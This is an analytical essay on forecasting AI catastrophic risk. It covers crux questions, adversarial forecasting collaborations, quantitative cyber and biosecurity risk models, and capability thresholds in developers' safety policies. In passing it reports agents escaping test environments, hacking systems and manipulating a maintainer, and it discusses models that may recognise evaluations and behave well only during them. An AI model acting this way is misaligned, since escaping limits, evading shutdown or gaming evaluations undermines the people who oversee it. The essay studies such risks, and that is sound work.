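Researchers have tried to compensate for the missing outcomes by comparing forecasters with one another. In reciprocal scoring, an organiser divides people with strong records into two separate teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the others to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to forecast the event as accurately as possible, because the other team will be trying to do the same.

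Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on questions that did have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast the weather, oil prices, Covid cases and similar quantities about four weeks ahead. The researchers told one group that prizes would go to the people closest to the real outcomes, another that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third that a lottery would decide. Lower numbers in the table mean greater accuracy:

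| What the forecasters were competing on | Median error (standardised) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (prizes by lottery) | −0.34 |
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters' answers | −0.52 |
| The superforecasters themselves | −0.87 |

People asked to predict the panel's estimates were as accurate as people asked to predict the events themselves, though they did slightly worse on a second measure that used each person's whole range of estimates. This is good evidence that the method gets people to make an effort. It is weaker evidence that the method works for extinction forecasts, because everyone could look up last week's Covid cases and oil prices, which pulled the group towards the right answer.

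The method has several stable outcomes, not all of them accurate. Karger and colleagues imagine three people guessing how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. If they are rewarded for agreeing, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. Karger and colleagues rule out the first two outcomes by assuming that at least one person is known to work hard whatever the others do, and that everyone who works hard expects to reach the same answer.

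A bias that all the forecasters share is a more serious problem. The paper's formal model assumes that each forecaster's information is centred on the truth. Suppose instead that the true risk of some catastrophe is 0.1%, but everyone has read the same books and now believes it is 3%. A forecaster who predicts 3% will get an excellent score, and one who works out the true risk and reports it will get a terrible one. The researchers reply that people with strong records are well calibrated on a broad range of questions, so nobody should expect them to be biased. That reply assumes their skill carries over to the new question, which is what the researchers need to show.

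In a 2022 paper, Karger and colleagues nevertheless recommended reciprocal scoring for existential risk as a supplement to ordinary scoring, and the tournament that year used it for its long-run questions. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that future participants will start from the medians that tournament published. In a second experiment, two teams gave similar estimates of how many lives various Covid policies would save. Scott Alexander raised the related concern in *Mantic Monday 11/15* that two teams could agree because both had found the same research paper.

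It is easy to mistake a prediction about other people's opinions for a prediction about the world. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the expert panel's 23% figure for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as a probability, but the figure was a forecast of the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate".

Suppose someone believes there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The institute asks them to predict the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" and scores the answer by squared error, so their best answer is the average, 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. If it scored by absolute error, their best answer would be the median, 10%. Neither answer is the probability they assign to rapid progress, and nobody can work back to that 20% without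 knowing how accurate they expect the panel to be.

The institute asked indirectly because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas the panel's vote will be on record. A reader who objected to the original report, titotal, suggested asking for both the probability and the vote, which would keep the scoring and also show what people believe. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so the figure is hard to interpret even with the corrected description.

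### Biases in both directions

If nobody can score the estimates, the next best thing is to ask what might distort them. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons to expect estimates of AI risk to be too high:

- **Who becomes an AI researcher.** Many people enter the field because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief.
- **Who becomes a forecaster.** Forecasting overlaps with effective altruism, so people worried about AI may be more likely to take it up.
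- **Social pressure.** Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause.
- **Penalties.** Because the logarithmic score punishes very low estimates so heavily, an uncertain forecaster has a reason to choose a number near the top of their range.

The first two are plausible, and averaging more forecasts won't remove a bias that the forecasters share. But neither shows how large the bias is, or even that the belief is wrong. People who think earthquakes are important are also more likely to become seismologists, which isn't evidence that they overestimate the importance of earthquakes.

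The argument about penalties is weaker. Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. Under both scoring rules, the best expected score comes from answering 0.505%, the average of the two. That is about fifty times the lower figure and half the higher one, but it is the correct probability for someone with those beliefs, so the incentive does not distort the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge this in a footnote, suggesting that a median might better match what people mean by a "true belief", but the average is the relevant number for a decision about a risk.

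There are also reasons to expect estimates to be too low. A commenter who thought Carlsmith's 5% was far too low complained that effective altruists tend to understate AI risk in public. People who earn a living from AI have an obvious motive to believe it is safe. Splitting a catastrophe into many steps can lower the total estimate, and people who give low probabilities score well over short track records. Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

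Narayanan and Kapoor mention in another footnote that such biases might exist, but set them aside as less persuasive because people who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers, while those who would leave it alone do not. That is a defensible view of who should carry the burden of proof in politics, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high. Nobody has measured the biases in either direction, so there is no sound way to correct a published figure for them.

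### Deciding without a reliable number

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended stating probabilities even for rare events, because words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different people and numbers at least let readers see a disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay supports her point, despite the essay's own conclusion. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called a 15% estimate of doom techno-optimistic, they objected that it was about a thousand times too high to be called that. Readers can work out that their own threshold for techno-optimism is around 0.015% only because they gave a number.

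Numerical estimates also let people find inconsistencies in someone's beliefs that a phrase like "extremely unlikely" would hide. In Hickman's example, a person puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happens, Hickman supposes, this person might raise the estimate to one in a thousand. That is inconsistent with the starting figures, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand would already contribute one in 100,000 to the total, ten times the original estimate. To be consistent, the person could raise the estimate to at most one in 10,000 after an attack.

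Hickman also points to Metaculus's forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while commentators were still contradicting one another. Russia invaded on February 24. This shows the value of tracking a forecast over time, but those forecasters got new evidence from troop movements every week and learned the outcome within months. Consistency and regular updates make an extinction estimate easier to discuss but don't make it accurate, since a person can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

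Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. In the most important reply to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of risk levels and are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. Englander accepted this but asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

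A government that does nothing is relying on a probability too, whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose a safety measure would cost $10 billion and cut the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by a tenth. It pays for itself if the probability of the disaster is above

$10 billion/(0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.1%

A government that accepts these figures but rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as though the probability is below 0.1%, so it can't also claim to have no view of the risk. It might have other reasons to reject the measure, such as doubts that it would work or objections to its effect on people's freedom.

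This kind of calculation can go wrong when the loss has no limit. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God is to exist. If extinction counts as the loss of every life that might ever have existed, almost any guess about its probability will justify almost any measure. They are right to resist that conclusion, and using a finite estimate of the loss avoids it.

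When the possible loss is finite, a rough probability is sometimes enough to decide whether to support a measure. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimates for extinction from AI were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Both are above the break-even point of 0.1%, so if the disaster in question were extinction, the two groups could support the same measure without settling their disagreement. Someone who thinks both groups are wildly wrong could still oppose it, but would need a reason to put the risk below 0.1%. If the measure cost $100 billion instead, the break-even point would be 1%, which lies between the two medians, and neither group could use its past accuracy scores to prove the other wrong.

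## Near-term questions that bear on long-run risk

If accuracy scores can't settle two people's disagreement about extinction, they could look for a question whose answer both can observe within a few years and that would give at least one of them a reason to change their estimate. Forecasters call this a crux. The question needs a clear answer and a deadline. Each person writes down the chance that the answer will be yes, along with what their long-run estimate would be after a yes and after a no. When the answer arrives, each should adopt the long-run estimate they wrote down for it.

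These numbers constrain one another:

today's estimate = P(yes) × estimate after yes + P(no) × estimate after no

The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

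A yes answer would be very good news, so a no answer must be slightly bad news. Likewise, someone who would be alarmed by a warning sign should be a little reassured if it hasn't appeared by the deadline.

One sceptic in the institute's study used this rule to correct their own estimate. They thought there was perhaps an even chance that events over the next seven years would change it, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. Someone who expects to be more worried later, on average, should be more worried already, so the sceptic raised the estimate from one in 100 million to one in ten million.

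### What a question is worth to one person

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the first of their two measures the value of information. It is the improvement in logarithmic score that a person expects from learning the answer. Write r for today's estimate, r₁ for the estimate after a yes and r₀ for the estimate after a no. Then

value of information = P(yes) × D(r₁, r) + P(no) × D(r₀, r)

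D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

In the 25% example, D is 0.123 for a yes and 0.0057 for a no, so the question is worth 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057, or about 0.029. That number is hard to interpret alone, so Rosenberg and colleagues divide it by the value of a perfect question, which would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. For someone who puts the risk at 25%, a perfect question is worth 0.562, so the example question resolves, on average, about 5% of that person's uncertainty.

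The measure multiplies the size of a change by its probability, so a disaster that would transform someone's views scores low if they are almost sure it won't happen.

### The 2023 collaboration

The institute designed its study after the 2022 tournament, in which neither side had persuaded the other. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

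The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on most questions and about an hour on each of four.

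The sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk. Each group could list the other's main arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well.

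The groups were much closer on a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human wellbeing. These were the median probabilities that AI would cause at least one of them:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

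The concerned participants and the sceptics both saw about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing, though not all of it. The concerned group put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100 at 32%, and the sceptics put it at 1%.

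### What would narrow the gap?

The second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much the answer to a question should reduce the disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues define disagreement as D(a, b) + D(b, a), where a and b are the two people's estimates. They subtract the disagreement expected after the answer from the disagreement today, so a positive result means the two people's estimates should end up closer together.

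One of the best questions was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The study illustrates it with two participants under the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
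| After a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| After a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave a yes 15% and Yael gave it 31.5%. The study pools the two by averaging their odds geometrically, which gives 22%. The expected gap is then

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

about one point less than today. On the logarithmic measure the reduction is 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues convert to a gap of 21.48 points. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would survive.

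The result is small because, by the weighted-average rule, Yael's expected probability after learning the answer is still 22.9%. The gap shrinks only because the pooled probability of a yes is lower than Yael's own. If two people give a question the same probability, learning the answer can't bring them closer in expectation on either measure. A question can therefore narrow the gap only if they predict its answer differently and the answer would change at least one person's long-run estimate. People who agree about the next few years but disagree about 2100 will find few such questions.

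Some questions will probably widen the gap between the concerned group and the sceptics. The concerned group's most informative question for 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their risk estimates. Both groups thought a yes unlikely, and a no would probably make the concerned group more worried. The median sceptic's estimate would not change with either answer.

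### Strong and weak cruxes

The table gives each group's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer to each question is yes and if it is no. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't always satisfy the weighted-average rule.

| Question, for 2030 | Concerned: yes / no | Sceptical: yes / no |
|---|---|---|
| US economy grows 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
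| US government requires testing before release | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AI solves a famous mathematics problem | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| Developers try to disable an AI after it seeks power | 30% / 18% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI swings a democratic election on its own | 20% / 21% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

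Growth of 4% a year was a poor crux because the US had seen similar rates before, and such growth could have causes other than AI. Even an unmistakable boom would be ambiguous evidence about risk. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about global growth of over 15% in a single year by 2070, ten participants said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said neither. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

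Most capability milestones failed for a related reason. Both groups expected AI to become very capable, but disagreed about whether it would then act against people and whether people could stop it. A demonstration of dangerous behaviour bears directly on that disagreement. Many sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real example, and the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold if METR found the three abilities.

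There were exceptions. Whether the computing power needed for a leading result would fall a hundredfold within a month was a fairly good crux, because both groups saw such a fall as a sign that AI was improving itself. Four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing subgoals such as acquiring resources would not have changed the median participant's estimate in either group. Some participants thought such examples were too easy to produce, and others couldn't tell what would count as one.

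Each group had 11 people, so the exact ranking of most questions is unreliable. When the researchers resampled the participants, only a few questions stayed near the top. For half of the concerned group, at least one question resolved 5% of their uncertainty; for half of the sceptical group, at least one resolved 10%. These figures are probably too high because they use each person's best result from more than 30 rough guesses.

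### Finding questions by interview

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to get better questions from experts. A conditional tree starts from a distant outcome and works through earlier events that would make it more or less likely. The outcome in this study was the human population falling below 5,000 by 2100 because of AI. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to name events, at several dates, that would substantially change their estimate, and turned the answers into 75 questions.

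Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. The researchers compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms.

The best 2030 question was whether AI systems would take over basic administrative powers in some country, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year. It resolved 3.55% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. The best popular question, about success in aligning superintelligence, resolved 0.28%.

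This is good evidence that a question's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is worth forecasting. The exact factor of nine is less certain, because eight people made the judgments and they spent a minute or less on some forecasts. The superforecasters also preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts put more weight on alignment, so a different panel could have chosen different questions. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public and paired each with the question about 2100, so anyone can record how the answers would change their estimate.

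### The 2023 questions in December 2026

Most of the collaboration's questions run until 2030, but several already look different from how they looked in 2023:

| Question | Concerned gave it | Sceptics gave it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous mathematics problem | 10% | 20% | It has, with the Riemann hypothesis among others |
| US growth averages 4% a year | 25% | 10% | No large AI effect on GDP yet |
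| 15% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem | 5% | 5% | About 0.6% named technology of any kind at the end of 2025 |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | One of the five, Paul Christiano, has become more worried |
| Developers try to disable an AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Some of the listed behaviour has occurred |
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 1% | Open until the end of 2030 |

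The sceptics gave the mathematics result twice the probability that the concerned group did, so worrying about AI did not help people foresee it. By the participants' figures, the result should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. But they may have been picturing one isolated success near the end of the decade. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three and a half years after the study, during a wave of other results. A participant could reasonably take the timing and the other results as evidence of faster progress than the question captured.

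The question about disabling an AI is harder to judge. It counts hacking and manipulating people without being told to as power-seeking behaviour, and the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test appears to have done both to a software maintainer. For the answer to be yes, developers must also try to disable or destroy the system. Withdrawing a model because of such behaviour would clearly count, but stopping a single test run probably shouldn't, because the question concerns a system that cost at least $10 million to develop.

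### Agents outside their test environments

Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported that December. People concerned about long-run AI risk can fairly count this as support for their view, because they had predicted that capable systems would go beyond the limits people set when doing so was useful.

Sceptics can fairly reply, as they could about the UK agent, that an agent can break out to finish a task without having a lasting aim to gain power. Breaking into a computer also doesn't show that an agent could keep control of it while people tried to shut the agent down. So the incidents alone aren't enough to conclude that the answer to the METR question is yes.

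How far an estimate should move depends on how much more likely such incidents are if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. Suppose the chances are 90% and 60%. The odds of catastrophe then rise by a factor of 1.5, which takes a sceptic from 0.12% to 0.18% and a concerned person from 20% to 27%. They end up further apart in percentage points, even though the evidence raised both their odds by the same factor. To move the sceptic from 0.12% to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe. It would be unreasonable to expect evidence that strong from agents escaping a test, since careless testing would produce such incidents in a fairly safe world too.

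A sceptic who had thought these incidents nearly impossible should make a larger update if they were unlikely in a safe world. If they were always likely, the sceptic should be able to explain why the earlier forecast missed them.

### Reasons a result may settle little

People may reinterpret a result once they see it, and the collaboration shows signs of this. Concerned participants mostly said that particular government policies would not change their estimates much, yet several lowered them when governments began paying attention. The concerned group's median estimate after two escalating AI disasters was 37% when they thought for ten minutes and 17% when they thought for about an hour, with individual answers in the longer exercise ranging from 6% to 90%. Some may have reasoned that a visible disaster would make governments act.

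Other adversarial collaborations have had similar results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had done joint research with their opponents. When asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of the complicated answers described real progress, such as learning when each side's theory holds, so scholars who don't change sides aren't always being stubborn.

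A second problem is that finding nothing means little if the test is poor. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If a test would detect the ability 80% of the time and never gives false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to 8%. If it would detect the ability only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 26%. This matters a great deal for the METR question, because the expected narrowing comes mostly from a "no" answer. Concerned people would worry less if years passed without the three abilities appearing, but their worry should fall much less if evaluators had weak tests or if models could recognise a test and behave well during it. Some participants found a "yes" partly reassuring, since it would mean that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

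Decisive evidence may also come too late. Two AI disasters in succession, the second bigger than the first, were among the events that would have raised the sceptics' estimates most, yet even these would have raised the median sceptic's estimate to only 1.3%. A government that waits for such evidence will get it after many deaths or billions of dollars of damage. A deadline of 2030 also suits someone who expects AI to overtake people in 2450 much better than someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

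### What a written commitment can fix

Writing the numbers down in advance makes it much harder to change the standard later without anyone noticing. It also exposes logically incoherent estimates, which led Rosenberg and colleagues to discard 13 answers, about 2% of the total. A good commitment specifies who will judge the outcome and how borderline cases will be treated. Before the 2026 incidents, for example, the two sides could have agreed on whether an escape during a test counts as power-seeking and whether stopping the agent counts as disabling the system. Otherwise, a sceptic may picture a harmless event that technically meets the wording, while a concerned person pictures an AI fighting off its developers.

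Committing to a prediction on a near-term question doesn't make the question relevant to long-run risk. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a joint project between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to choose peripheral tests. A theory may also need extra assumptions to make a prediction, in which case a failed prediction is only weak evidence against it. Forecasters are similarly tempted to choose questions that are easy to score.

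A list of separate questions also can't capture how a person thinks the events fit together. The collaboration didn't ask what participants would believe if several surprising things happened at once, which is roughly what happened in 2026. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting one's own probabilities into another person's whole model and looking at the result. That could show whether two people disagree about the inputs or about how the world works.

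The changes forecasters say they would make to their estimates may also be wrong. There is little evidence on whether people are well calibrated when they predict how a future event would affect their beliefs, and a forecaster who follows through on a poorly chosen change will still be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues propose checking, as questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. This would measure consistency, but not whether their estimates for 2100 had become more accurate.

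## Risk models and rules built on measured capability

Someone who would raise their long-run estimate after an AI passes a particular test must have some idea of how passing it leads to harm. A quantitative risk model writes that idea down for one kind of harm, usually over a single year. The modeller picks a scenario, divides it into steps that all have to succeed, and estimates the numbers first without AI and then with an AI that gets a given test score:

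expected harm = attempts × chance that every step succeeds × harm per success

### An invented example

Suppose criminals break into small companies and hold their data to ransom. The numbers in the first column come from past cases. The second column gives a middle estimate for each number once criminals have an AI that passes some hacking test, with a range that should contain the true value 80% of the time.

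| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 2,000 (1,000 to 4,000) |
| Chance of getting in | 20% | 30% (20% to 45%) |
| Chance of then reaching important data | 25% | 30% (20% to 45%) |
| Loss per successful attack | $400,000 | $400,000 ($200,000 to $800,000) |
| Loss a year | $20 million | $72 million |

Multiplying all the low ends gives $8 million, and multiplying all the high ends gives $648 million. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because four estimates would rarely all be wrong in the same direction. Modellers therefore use a Monte Carlo simulation, the method of repeated random draws that Bates applied to AI risk. If each range is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 80% of the results fall between $23 million and $224 million. The average result is about $107 million, well above the median of $72 million, because a few very large results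 raise it. But if people who overrate AI's help with one step also overrate it with the others, the errors are not independent, and the range of $8 million to $648 million is more appropriate.

The model can also put a value on a safeguard. One that halved the number of attempts would save about $53 million a year on average, a figure that can't be derived from a test score alone. But the test score is the only measured value in the second column. The ranges are judgments about what that score means for criminals.

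### Models of AI-enabled cybercrime

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine models of this kind, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states. It links each model to Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a test that uses 40 real software flaws.

For ransomware attacks on small firms, the researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to estimate how test performance would change each part of the risk model. Each expert made 50 estimates for that scenario, with a discussion and a second round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

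The humans and the AI both estimated the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities were close, but the AI's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the AI's, so the results for the other eight scenarios may be much too low.

The AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, a flaw in the method that cut rare, very costly outcomes out of the average. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

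The simulation handles correlation well because each run takes all its inputs from one expert. This keeps a pessimist's answers together, which Bates's calculation did not do.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to convert companies' safety rules into dollars of expected harm. They rejected Cybench as an indicator because leading models now solve about 93% of it. Murray and colleagues had treated a perfect score on both tests as a future scenario, and within a year half of that future had nearly arrived. Anterola and colleagues relied instead on a simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps:

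| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The last two models completed the same number of steps on average, but one finished the attack three times as often. A company that tracked only the average would have missed the difference.

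The inputs to these cyber models have very different support:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| AI's score on a test | Measurement |
| Total cost of cybercrime, about $500 billion a year | Surveys and security spending, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| Chance that each step of an attack succeeds without AI | Patchy records, corrected by experts, since attackers rarely report failures |
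| How much a given score helps attackers | Expert or AI judgment |
| How much restricting access to a model reduces harm | The modellers' assumptions |

Anterola and colleagues calculate that to keep the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to limit attackers' exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion in harm a year. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the added harm falls to about $13 billion, which is still over the threshold. But that check varies the best-supported input, the cost of cybercrime, and not the guesses about how much AI helps attackers. The $1 billion threshold also comes from a California law about single incidents, while their calculation totals a year of attacks.

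### The biosecurity forecasts

Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. Another approach is to skip the steps and ask people for the total. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that did this with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. These were the experts' medians:

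| Condition | Risk in the year |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI gives half of non-experts a specified laboratory ability | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The first capability, matching virologists on a test, raises the estimated risk fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. Most participants expected it after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. By the weighted-average rule for cruxes, someone whose estimate rises fivefold on learning of a capability can't have given that capability more than a 20% chance. Anyone who held these estimates should now put the risk near 1.5%, unless the result made them doubt that the test was a good indicator of danger.

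The safeguards remove about two thirds of the risk in the third row, so an expert could accept the alarming estimate and still think that governments and companies can do a lot to reduce the risk.

None of these estimates is a measurement, and a single year can hardly test risks this small, but trials can test some of the inputs much sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a follow-up in which forecasters saw one another's forecasts and the results of a randomised trial of how AI affects beginners' laboratory work. Their estimates of the risk then moved into a notably narrower range, which may be due partly to the trial results and partly to forecasters imitating one another.

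### Pricing disasters nobody has seen

A stepwise model covers only the scenarios someone thought to include. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a routine for finding more. One team writes detailed stories of possible AI disasters, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how often each would happen and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats.

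The idea has a precedent in US terrorism insurance. The government's programme has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical bombing in Atlanta, which nobody was predicting. The scenario was detailed enough to specify the street corner and the wind direction.

Carpenter and colleagues divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has imagined. Writing stories moves events from the last group into the second. In their simplest model, disasters arrive at random at a steady rate and each causes a random loss, so the average yearly loss is the rate times the average loss. Take two imagined disasters, one that would happen every 200 years and cost $50 billion, and one that would happen every 50 years and cost $2 billion. Together they add

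$50 billion/200 + $2 billion/50 = $290 million a year,

where an analyst who counted only past disasters would have written zero.

Zero is clearly a worse answer than $290 million, but the $290 million depends entirely on the two rates. An underwriter can price a wrecked building from records of other wrecked buildings, but there are no such records for how often an AI disaster would happen. Detail can also make a story seem more likely than it is, though keeping the underwriters independent of the writers should help. Carpenter and colleagues think the routine would restrain pessimists too, because an underwriter can give an implausible story a very low rate. They accept that it can't remove the deeper uncertainty.

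### If a test shows X, do Y

A developer can also set long-run probabilities aside and commit to adding a certain safeguard or holding a model back if a test shows that the model has some dangerous ability. People who put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and people who put it at 20% can both agree to such a rule. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's 2025 count of twelve companies' safety policies, of which nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development.

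*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists some numerical thresholds, including a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks (the AI company Magic) and the discovery of flaws that a human team would need a month or more to find (Meta). OpenAI once proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity, then removed it for unknown reasons. Other thresholds have no numbers. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so a model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without having set a threshold for it.

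Murray and colleagues object that rules built on measured capability never measure risk, so nobody can tell whether the required safeguard is sufficient. They are right, and every threshold contains a hidden judgment about how much danger is acceptable. A risk model can make that judgment explicit, even if its estimates are too rough to set the threshold exactly.

The wording of a rule can also defeat its purpose. Anterola and colleagues want extra safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. To keep one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty,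 so the rule has to specify the number of attempts. It also has to specify the computing budget, because success rates keep rising as models get more computing power.

Companies can also rewrite their own rules. The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, took effect on July 8 and is the fifth since February (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company should correct a bad threshold when it learns more, but outsiders then need to check whether the change improved the rule or only made it easier to satisfy. California's law can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for having a weak one.

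### When the tests run out

A capability threshold works only if the test can still distinguish between models near that threshold. Suppose a company must tighten its security once its AI can do a month-long project, but the hardest task in its tests is a week-long project. If a model passes everything, the company can't tell whether the model's limit is just over a week or well over a month. The company can assume the model has crossed the threshold, wait for a better test or use its judgment.

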